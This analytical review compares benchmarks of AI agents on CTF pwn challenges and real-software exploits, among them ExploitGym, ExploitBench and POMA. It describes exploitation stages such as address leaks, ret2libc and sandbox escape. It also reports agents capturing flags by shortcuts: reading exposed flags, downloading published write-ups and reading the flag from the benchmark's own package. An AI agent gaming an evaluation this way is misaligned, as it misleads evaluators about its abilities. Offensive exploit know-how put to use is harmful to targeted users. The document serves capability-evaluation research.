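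These 17 cases are the minimum number influenced by memory or published solutions, because an agent that remembered a write-up and followed its steps would have carried out an attack and been counted in the first row. The team also had no reference solutions to compare with the traces. The 72.9% measures how often an agent demonstrated an attack, but not how often it came up with the attack itself or used the one the challenge author intended.

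Errors could also go in the opposite direction on trivial challenges, where reading an exposed flag may be the whole task. The team says that even human reviewers can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut in these cases. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 attempts and agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that none had been demonstrated.

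Counting only flags from executed attacks lowers each model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changes the ranking. The share of flags without an executed attack behind them ranges from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. It also varies between models on the same challenge. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 40.3% had some flags from executed attacks and some from other routes.

Identifying unsupported flag recoveries requires a close reading of the traces. Searching a program file for readable text can be legitimate analysis, but it can also reveal a flag that somebody left there. A simple detector based on such commands marked 28.2% of the executed attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported recoveries, so it barely distinguished between them.

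The percentages pool all the categories, so they don't include a separate rate for pwn. In every category except web, including pwn, agents that reached the exploitation stage mostly wrote and ran a script. Their techniques varied much more in the earlier stage, when they analysed the vulnerability. In a pwn task, an agent would read the protections and choose a technique during that analysis, so it is probably the best place in a trace to look for recognition.

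### One pwn trace

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes a D-CIPHER run on target_practice, a 2023 CSAW challenge in NYU CTF Bench. According to checksec, NX and the canary are on, RELRO is partial and PIE is off. The program asks for a value and jumps to it as an address. It also contains a helper function that prints the flag.

The agent checked the protections, listed the function names, noticed the helper and read the decompiled main function. It then gave the program the helper's address and received the flag. Neither the canary nor NX hindered this approach, though PIE would have.

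The trace shows the agent working from the program to the exploit, but not whether the model had read a write-up of this challenge in training. Even a model that had never seen it would benefit from knowing the convention, because an unused function that prints the flag in a small program strongly suggests to an experienced player that the exploit should make the program run that function.

In another run, the agent could search the web. It began with a general query about CTF techniques, read a beginner's guide to common pwn flaws and compared them with the program. It eventually used the same helper function. A human player might search in much the same way, which is very different from looking up the flag.

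### Training on archived challenges

Developers can also deliberately train models on write-ups and old challenges. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, turned 658 challenges from pwn.college's archive of past competitions into training environments. The challenges come from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025, and 163 are pwn challenges.

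Setting up one old challenge by hand can take an expert an hour. The team instead had a language model write the configuration files for each Docker container, which took about half a second per challenge. Of the 658 environments, 650 started properly and responded on the network in all three rounds of testing. The team also tested a tenth of them by hand.

DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder then attempted the challenges and solved 274 of them. The team kept 486 successful runs as training examples, at most two per challenge. Only 20 of the solved challenges, about 7%, were pwn, although pwn made up a quarter of the environments.

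Some of the challenges that both models solved have names that reveal the technique, such as chainofrope, bankroppery and ret2system. But both models failed ret-of-the-rops, so a revealing name wasn't always enough.

Write-ups helped during this stage. The team matched 150 of the challenges with at least one write-up, removed the flags and gave the text to the models as a hint. In a separate comparison, hints raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on pwn from 14.7% to 20.9% and Qwen3-Coder's from 7.9% to 9.1%. These figures include the many challenges without a write-up, so the effect on those with one was probably larger. Since the models had no flags to copy, the gains must have come from the explanations. But each write-up explains one challenge, so the comparison can't show whether the models learned a technique or followed a known solution.

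The team deleted the hints from the successful runs and then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on those runs. The table shows the results for the largest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Pwn tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 2 | 65.9% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 38 | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | 40 | 2 | 5.0% | 17.5% |

Across all three benchmarks, the success rate rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, a large gain from so few examples. Zhuo and colleagues had removed challenges that also appear in the benchmarks, so remembered flags are unlikely to explain the gain. But it is little evidence of improvement on pwn. On InterCode-CTF, the gain amounts to about 16 tasks, of which at most two can be pwn.

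The gain is good evidence that the model learned something about CTF challenges as a genre. The archive and the benchmarks contain the same kind of self-contained puzzle, and the archive even includes other CSAW challenges from years that NYU CTF Bench covers. A model trained on successful runs might learn to check a program's protections first, look for a helper function, write a script and keep going until it sees a string in the right format. These habits would help on another set of challenges.

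Some of these habits, such as checking protections, would also help with ordinary software, but others, such as looking for a function that prints the flag, are useful only in a puzzle. The three benchmarks can't show how much of the gain comes from each kind, because both raise the score. To find out, the team would have had to test the models on software that nobody wrote as a challenge, both before and after training.

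### Fresh and altered challenges

Lee and colleagues compared old challenges with new ones. They entered GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two harnesses, in five live competitions in 2025, and ran the same systems on 180 older tasks from NYU CTF Bench. With three attempts of about three dollars each, the systems solved an average of 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones.

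The models may have seen solutions to the old challenges, but the new ones may also have been harder. CTFtime gives each competition a weight that roughly measures its difficulty. The weights averaged 39.64 for the live competitions and 31.64 for the old ones. The team says it can't separate the two effects.

These models are also well behind those of 2026. If the DiceCTF account is right, newer models can solve most of the pwn challenges in a hard competition before anyone has written them up. Memorisation could still inflate their scores on old benchmarks, but they would be able to solve pwn challenges without it.

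In another test, the team told GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rely on their own reasoning and not use pretrained knowledge about the challenge. Their combined solves on NYU CTF Bench fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The team attributes the drop to contamination, but a model may be unable to follow such an instruction, or may follow it too broadly and avoid techniques it could legitimately use. The drop is also small enough that, if the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

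The evidence of copying is much clearer. With a web search tool, D-CIPHER's success rate on the benchmark rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and the logs contained 71 attempts to use published flags or write-ups. On roppity, the agent downloaded a file from a player's public repository. On another challenge, it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it.

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) altered existing challenges instead. They took 16 Python tasks from Cybench and InterCode-CTF that strong models could already solve and made 23 variants of each, changing how the code looked but not what it did. They tested 13 model configurations, with five runs on every version, including the originals.

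Success rates stayed at about 94% or 95% when the team inserted unused functions or conditions. They fell to 64.0% when the team combined several kinds of inserted code, and to 28.4% when it used a tool that encrypts the text in a program and compresses the code. Models that had memorised the appearance of the source code should have had trouble with the simpler changes too, so the high scores on those changes suggest the models could follow the program.

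The flag presumably stayed the same, since the programs still did the same thing, so a model that remembered it could have submitted it for any version. If models had usually done this, obfuscation shouldn't have mattered much. The large drop is therefore evidence that they usually needed to read the code.

None of these altered tasks is pwn. Lee and colleagues' systems solved between two and six of the 34 pwn tasks in NYU CTF Bench, but their breakdown by category doesn't cover the live competitions. Many of the pwn attempts failed because the agent's script stalled waiting for output that the program never sent, which had nothing to do with memory or technique.

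Honarvar and colleagues say their approach could work for other programming languages. For pwn, evaluators would also have to change how the program is built, because renaming a variable in the source does little to affect an exploit against the compiled program. They could rebuild roppity with a different buffer length and a new flag, then again with a canary and a way to leak it. A model that solved the original but neither rebuild would probably be relying on a remembered solution. One that solved the original and only the first rebuild could apply ret2libc but would have trouble extending it.

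## Comparisons with real software

People practise on CTF challenges partly because they expect the skills to carry over to real work. Happe and Cito (2025) write in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* that empirical research supports this expectation, and that people can apply the patterns and techniques from CTF exercises in real penetration tests, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

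Happe and Cito cite three publications for this claim: their own 2023 study of offensive security professionals, a two-page paper on a CTF platform for an introductory class, and an evaluation of open-source CTF platforms as e-learning tools. They don't describe how any of the three measured transfer. Two of them are about teaching, and a student who learns from a CTF won't necessarily do better on a client's network.

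Happe and Cito suspect that CTF challenges are a poor proxy for a penetration tester's work, though they think the challenges are good practice. Their claim is about penetration testing in general, not pwn specifically. They reason that penetration testers mostly look for misconfigurations and exploit known vulnerabilities, while writing new exploits matters more to security researchers. The OSCP, a well-known certification for penetration testers, has moved away from exploit writing, such as buffer overflows, towards web flaws and attacks on Windows networks.

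Even strong evidence that people's CTF skills transfer to real software might not apply to models. Someone who can solve a hard ret2libc challenge has almost certainly also learned to use a debugger, read unfamiliar code and recover from mistakes. A model can learn ret2libc well from write-ups and still fail at something no human player would find hard, as GPT-4o did when it left out the newline that submits a command.

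*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what AI agents can do in the real world, and that pass/fail scores can't distinguish general ability from a good fit to the benchmark. The survey covers every kind of attack, including attacks on websites and company networks, so three 2026 benchmarks that use flaws from real software are more direct evidence about memory corruption.

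### How real targets differ besides their protections

A player can read the whole source code of the challenge baby_boi in a minute. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, has millions of lines. An attacker who knows where a flaw is still has to learn how the surrounding code allocates memory and what else they can influence.

Real programs also have stricter input requirements. A pwn challenge typically prints a prompt and copies whatever the player types into a buffer. A flaw in a video library may lie behind several stages of parsing, so the attacker has to build a file valid enough to reach the flaw that also contains the values the exploit needs. V8's input is itself a program, and some flaws appear only when the engine compiles that program in a particular way.

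The largest difference may be that real software isn't guaranteed to have an exploitable flaw. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that CTF benchmarks work under a "presumption of guilt", because the agent knows that its target is vulnerable. Some of its own tests, which mostly involve web applications, mix vulnerable machines with fully patched ones without disclosing how many are vulnerable.

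A target can also have a real flaw that nobody can exploit. Some memory errors crash a program but give the attacker no useful control over what happens next. A CTF player who is stuck keeps looking because they know a solution exists, but with real software, giving up may be the right decision.

Real exploits can be unreliable. Happe and Cito point out that a failed attempt may crash the target and end the attack, whereas designers of test environments often assume that each step works every time. In a jeopardy contest, a player whose exploit crashes the program can usually reconnect.

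### ExploitGym: real flaws with switchable protections

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 flaws from real software. Of these, 520 are in userspace programs, meaning applications and libraries that run outside the operating system's kernel. These programs come from 161 projects, including the video library FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 flaws are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel. The paper's authors include staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the academic authors designed the benchmark, and the companies mainly provided access to models and helped with some runs.

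In ExploitGym, an agent receives a program's source code, the compiled program, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has two hours to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether an agent can find a flaw. It also removes much of the difficulty of the input format, because the input provided already reaches the flaw.

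Wang and colleagues ran the main test with the protections off, then re-ran each model's successes with them on. The table has the results for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Target | Flaws | Protections that the team can switch | Mythos Preview, off → on | GPT-5.5, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | 520 | Canary; ASLR with PIE | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 |
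| V8 | 185 | ASLR; V8's heap sandbox | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | Kernel address randomization; access to user namespaces | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| Total | 898 | | 157 → 45 | 120 → 21 |

The heap sandbox is meant to keep an attacker who corrupts a JavaScript object from reaching the rest of the program's memory. User namespaces are a Linux feature that lets ordinary processes reach parts of the kernel normally reserved for administrators, so blocking them reduces the amount of kernel code an attacker can target.

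The userspace switches don't include NX or RELRO, which presumably stay as each build left them. If so, the userspace programs in the main test had much the same settings as a ret2libc exercise, with NX on, no canary and fixed addresses. Under these conditions, Mythos Preview exploited about a fifth of the 520 flaws.

With the protections on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. GPT-5.4 kept three of its 54, and the other four models, which had 15 successes or fewer, kept none. When agents got past address randomization in userspace programs, they sometimes overwrote only part of an address and guessed the rest, a technique the Fusion exercises also teach.

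The protections also widened the gap between the top two models. Mythos Preview had about 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 with protections off and 2.1 times as many with them on. But in the kernel, GPT-5.5 was ahead in both cases. The models ran in different harnesses, and Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, so the comparison isn't purely between models.

### What the second run measures

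It would be wrong to read the second set of numbers as success rates on all 898 flaws. Mythos Preview's 45 successes come from the 157 flaws it had already exploited, and nobody tried the other 741 with protections on. An agent could fail on the first attempt and succeed on a second one, even a harder one. If q is the chance of success on one of those 741 flaws, the expected total with protections on is

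45 + 741q

so each percentage point of q would add about seven successes. q is probably small, but it doesn't have to be zero.

A second problem would make the protections look more effective than they are. Agents behave differently from run to run, and some first-run successes were partly luck. If Mythos Preview repeated 70% of its successes with every protection still off, its total would drop from 157 to about 110. Wang and colleagues don't say how many successes would repeat, so the fall from 157 to 45 combines the effect of the protections with ordinary variation, though variation alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large.

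In one run that the team describes in detail, the protections did stop an exploit. GPT-5.4 started from a V8 flaw that crashed only the debug version of the engine, which developers use for testing. On the normal version, the supplied input produced a harmless error message. The agent worked out why the error occurred, found a way to read memory that should have been off limits, and eventually ran code. When the team turned the protections back on, the exploit failed because randomization prevented the agent from working out addresses reliably and the sandboxes blocked the forged objects that later steps depended on.

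### What ExploitGym keeps from CTFs

ExploitGym uses real vulnerabilities but borrows a good deal from CTFs. The agent proves success by submitting a flag, and the environment generates a new flag each time, so a memorized one is useless. For userspace programs, the exploit has to run a separate helper on the target that reads the flag. This helper is similar to a CTF puzzle's "win function", except that the agent must already be able to run code to use it. The agent can also reset the target to a clean state as often as it likes.

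The programs also differ from what users install. Many of the userspace flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that finds crashes by running software on automatically generated inputs. Its builds include checks that stop the program at the first memory error, which would make exploitation impossible, so the team rebuilt every program without them. Like the builders of CTF benchmarks, the team also had to decide what counts as a fair solution. It removed some convenience functions from the V8 test program because they would have let an agent read the flag without exploiting anything.

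Capturing a flag did not reliably show that an agent had exploited the specified flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but used the specified flaw for only 120 of them, while Mythos Preview captured 226 and used it for 157. Mythos Preview therefore leads by about 8% in total flags and by about 31% in flags captured through the specified flaw.

More often, an agent studying the specified flaw noticed a more powerful one nearby and switched to it. Less often, it decided the specified flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for others. A CTF author might call these unintended solutions. For someone worried about attacks, finding an extra flaw in real software is arguably more impressive than exploiting the one supplied. But it doesn't show whether a particular flaw is dangerous, which is what Wang and colleagues wanted to measure.

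Other AI agents judged which flaw each exploit had used. On 58 runs that people had also labelled, the GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the human labels every time, while the Claude judge twice accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw. Only a Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's runs. If it made the same error at the same rate, about five of the model's 157 successes exploited unrelated flaws, too few to change the ranking.

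ExploitGym doesn't have a known exploit for every flaw, so a failure is harder to interpret than in a CTF. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was unexploitable. They may sometimes have been right, whereas every pwn challenge is exploitable. All the runs together exploited 239 different flaws. The number of flaws that are exploitable with protections off is therefore between 239 and 898, so Mythos Preview exploited between 17% and 66% of them in two hours.

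### ExploitBench: sixteen steps within one exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), also published in May, measures a narrower set of targets in more detail. It tests 41 V8 flaws, each on a default release build with its protections on, including ASLR, canaries and the heap sandbox. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no input that triggers it.

The benchmark divides an exploit into 16 steps in five tiers, with tier 1 at the top. Each of the last three columns covers one tier and gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model completed at least one step in that tier during any of three runs, each limited to 300 turns.

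| Tier | Steps | What the agent has to demonstrate | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | It can reach the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | It can trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 |
| 3 | 4 | It can locate, forge or change data inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | It can leak addresses or use memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | It can redirect the program and run code of its choice | 18 | 1 | 0 |

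Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. In the standard setup, none of the eight public models did this on any of them. GPT-5.5 reached tier 1 on one flaw, where it redirected the program but didn't go on to run code. It did run code on that flaw in one run with Codex, OpenAI's command-line tool. Codex also cut the average cost of a GPT-5.5 run from $51 to $10. It raised the number of flaws on which the model reached tier 3 from 13 to 20, but not the number on which it got past the sandbox.

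A pass/fail test would have given seven of the eight public models a zero, but the tiers separate them. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, triggered five flaws and never got further, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached tier 3 on more flaws than any other public model but couldn't escape the sandbox. The bottom tier is less informative, because the patch shows which code is flawed and sometimes comes with a test that exercises it.

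Mythos Preview reached tier 3 on 35 flaws and went on to tier 2 on 60% of them. GPT-5.5 did so on two of 13, or 15%. Escaping the sandbox was therefore an obstacle for both models, though a much smaller one for Mythos Preview. Lee and Brumley say that Mythos Preview passed from tier 3 to tier 2 almost every time, but they calculate this only for the 21 flaws on which it reached tier 2, which nearly guarantees that result.

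A later paper, *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), uses the same five tiers and separately reports the share of runs that reach tier 2 or 1, because several public models had struggled at those tiers. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the May scores are from an earlier generation.

### A ladder compared with a series of puzzles

ExploitBench's tiers resemble the levels of a course such as Fusion, where each level adds something to learn, but the tiers all concern the same flaw. In a course, each level is a separate program, and its author supplies whatever the lesson doesn't cover, so a player who can't find a leak may still solve a later level that prints an address. ExploitBench doesn't give the agent an address it has failed to find.

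A model that solves one puzzle about format-string leaks and another about ret2libc has shown both skills, but not that it can use the first to make the second possible. Running code in V8 requires the agent to connect every step of the exploit. However, 41 flaws in one engine cover only a small part of exploitation, while a few dozen puzzles can sample many techniques.

Only the final step requires a complete exploit. The lower tiers are more like separate exercises than their order suggests, because an agent keeps credit for a step even if its next attempt no longer achieves it, and the published counts combine three runs. A model could therefore earn one tier 3 step in its first run and another in its second without ever getting both to work together.

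Lee and Brumley also guard against remembered solutions. Their grader tests each submission three times, each time with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if it works every time. In the standard runs, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses that the agent had leaked or guessed, and none of them earned credit. Lee and Brumley think agents drew on known techniques, much as a human researcher would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

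### Whether to test with protections off

Lee and Brumley object to tests that turn off protections real users have on. In their view, disabling a protection like the V8 sandbox changes "the capability being measured." An agent that exploits V8 without the sandbox has skipped the stage where most of the public models in ExploitBench got stuck.

Wang and colleagues test with protections on and off for two reasons. Defence designers can find out how much each protection hinders an AI attacker, and AI researchers can study whether a model can work through several barriers in a row. A test that always leaves the protections on has no baseline for measuring their effect.

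Both arguments seem right, and the disagreement is mostly about which number should come first. ExploitGym's headline figure of 157 successes would badly mislead a reader who took it as the number of flaws that Mythos Preview could exploit in ordinary installations. The figure of 45 is closer to that number, subject to the reservations above. ExploitBench avoids this problem, and its tiers recover some of the information it loses by not switching protections on and off, because a run that ends in tier 3 got stuck at the sandbox.

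The V8 results show how much benchmark design matters. With protections on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws, about 9%, and 18 of ExploitBench's 41, about 44%. Several differences could explain the gap. ExploitBench supplies the patch and counts the best of three runs, whereas ExploitGym withholds the patch and re-ran only earlier successes. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench qualify for Google's $10,000 reward for a working exploit, while many of ExploitGym's came from automated crash reports, and Wang and colleagues say such flaws are often less exploitable.

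Both benchmarks run V8 in a standalone test program instead of the complete browser, so they leave out the additional sandbox that Chrome places around the process that displays a page. "Default build" is accurate for the engine, but someone browsing the web has at least one more layer of defence. An attacker who succeeded at everything in ExploitBench would still have to escape Chrome's sandbox to take over a user's machine.

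### POMA: puzzles and real flaws in one study

*POMA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 55 CTF pwn challenges and 10 tasks based on flaws in real software. It tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-v4-flash and Qwen-3.6-plus, and recorded the furthest point in each run that was confirmed by the target's behaviour.

The results were poor on both. Of the 157 runs that worked towards a flag, one got it. In 114, the model sent input to the program, but nothing confirmed that the input worked as intended. In another 32, the model got what looked like a leaked address but never verified it. The remaining ten stopped earlier.

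On the real software, the model had to write an input that crashed the vulnerable version in the right way and didn't crash the patched one. None of the ten attempts met all the conditions. Four inputs caused an unrelated crash, one reached the wrong part of the program's data, and one made the two versions behave differently but caused the wrong crash. The other four failed before the flaw came into play because the program couldn't parse their format, something that hardly matters in most pwn challenges.

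One success in 157 and none in ten don't show which kind of target is harder, because a model with a success rate of one in 157 would fail ten tasks in a row about 94% of the time. The goals also differ, and the real tasks have, if anything, the easier one. A CTF task requires a complete exploit, while a reproduction task requires only the correct crash, which is roughly tier 4 in ExploitBench and the starting point in ExploitGym.

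Zhang, Zhao and colleagues deliberately gave all four models the same minimal harness, with no built-in exploitation expertise. This is reasonable for comparing the models with each other, but the team says it limits what the results show about full agents. The harness can greatly affect a model's score, and the team cites another model, GLM-5.1, which scored 84.0% in one harness and 68.7% in another. Several of POMA's experiments also consist of single runs, which the team treats as descriptions and not as a ranking.

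### How weak and strong results can both be right

POMA's models captured one flag, while according to the account of DiceCTF, language models solved nearly every pwn challenge there. The DiceCTF players may have helped the models and were free to use the best tools they could find. POMA's models had no such help, and two of them are from cheaper product lines. The same event could produce both results if the models needed good tooling, several attempts or occasional human corrections to finish an exploit.

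GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the setup matters, because it appears in all three benchmarks. It exploited 120 real flaws in ExploitGym with protections off and, in a separate test, solved most of the Cybench tasks it attempted, so it doesn't lack basic knowledge of exploitation. It isn't clear how many of the failures in POMA were GPT-5.5's, because POMA doesn't break down the 157 runs by model.

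The team's more detailed measurements suggest where the models needed help. Claude Sonnet 5 passed the strategy stage, in which it had to propose a suitable approach, on 17 of the 55 CTF challenges, but it passed the implementation stage on none. In a smaller experiment, the team measured how completely models put the right values in the right places in their code. The models scored 7% without help, 42% when given the correct facts about the program, and 100% only when also told where each fact belonged in the code.

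A model can therefore recognise that a challenge calls for ret2libc and still be far from writing a working exploit. Of the models' 447 attempts to fix an exploit after feedback, 34 made confirmed progress, 32 lost some of what had already worked, and nearly all the rest changed nothing that the team could confirm. The team suggests that a harness might prevent some of these failures by recording verified addresses and warning the model when a restart has made them invalid, but hasn't tested this.

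### The comparison these studies leave out

None of these three benchmarks runs the same models with the same tooling on both CTF challenges and real software under matched protections. ExploitGym turns protections on and off in real programs but contains no CTF challenges. ExploitBench also has no CTF challenges, and it keeps protections on throughout. POMA includes both kinds of target but sets different goals for each and doesn't vary the protections.

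A suitable experiment would need to test models on both puzzles and real programs, each with the protections off and on. Every task would have the same goal, such as running code, and each model would get the same harness, time limit and number of attempts. If a model exploited 80% of the puzzles and 20% of the real programs with the same protections, protections couldn't explain the gap. If turning them on halved its successes on puzzles but cut them by nine-tenths on real programs, puzzle scores would understate how much protections hinder it on real programs.

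Puzzle authors supply ways around the protections they leave on, such as the menu option that reveals the canary in unlimited subway, so matching the protection settings wouldn't be enough. Researchers would also have to match the available leaks, or at least report them. Otherwise a model might do better on the protected puzzles because their authors had given more help.

The real programs would also need exploits that are known to work under each setting, so that a failure couldn't be due to an unexploitable flaw. Wang and colleagues found that such exploits are scarce, but part of ExploitGym's kernel set comes from Google's kernelCTF programme, whose entries include a working exploit and a detailed write-up. Using these entries would give the experiment real flaws with known solutions, but it would also bring back the problem of models that have already been exposed to the solutions.
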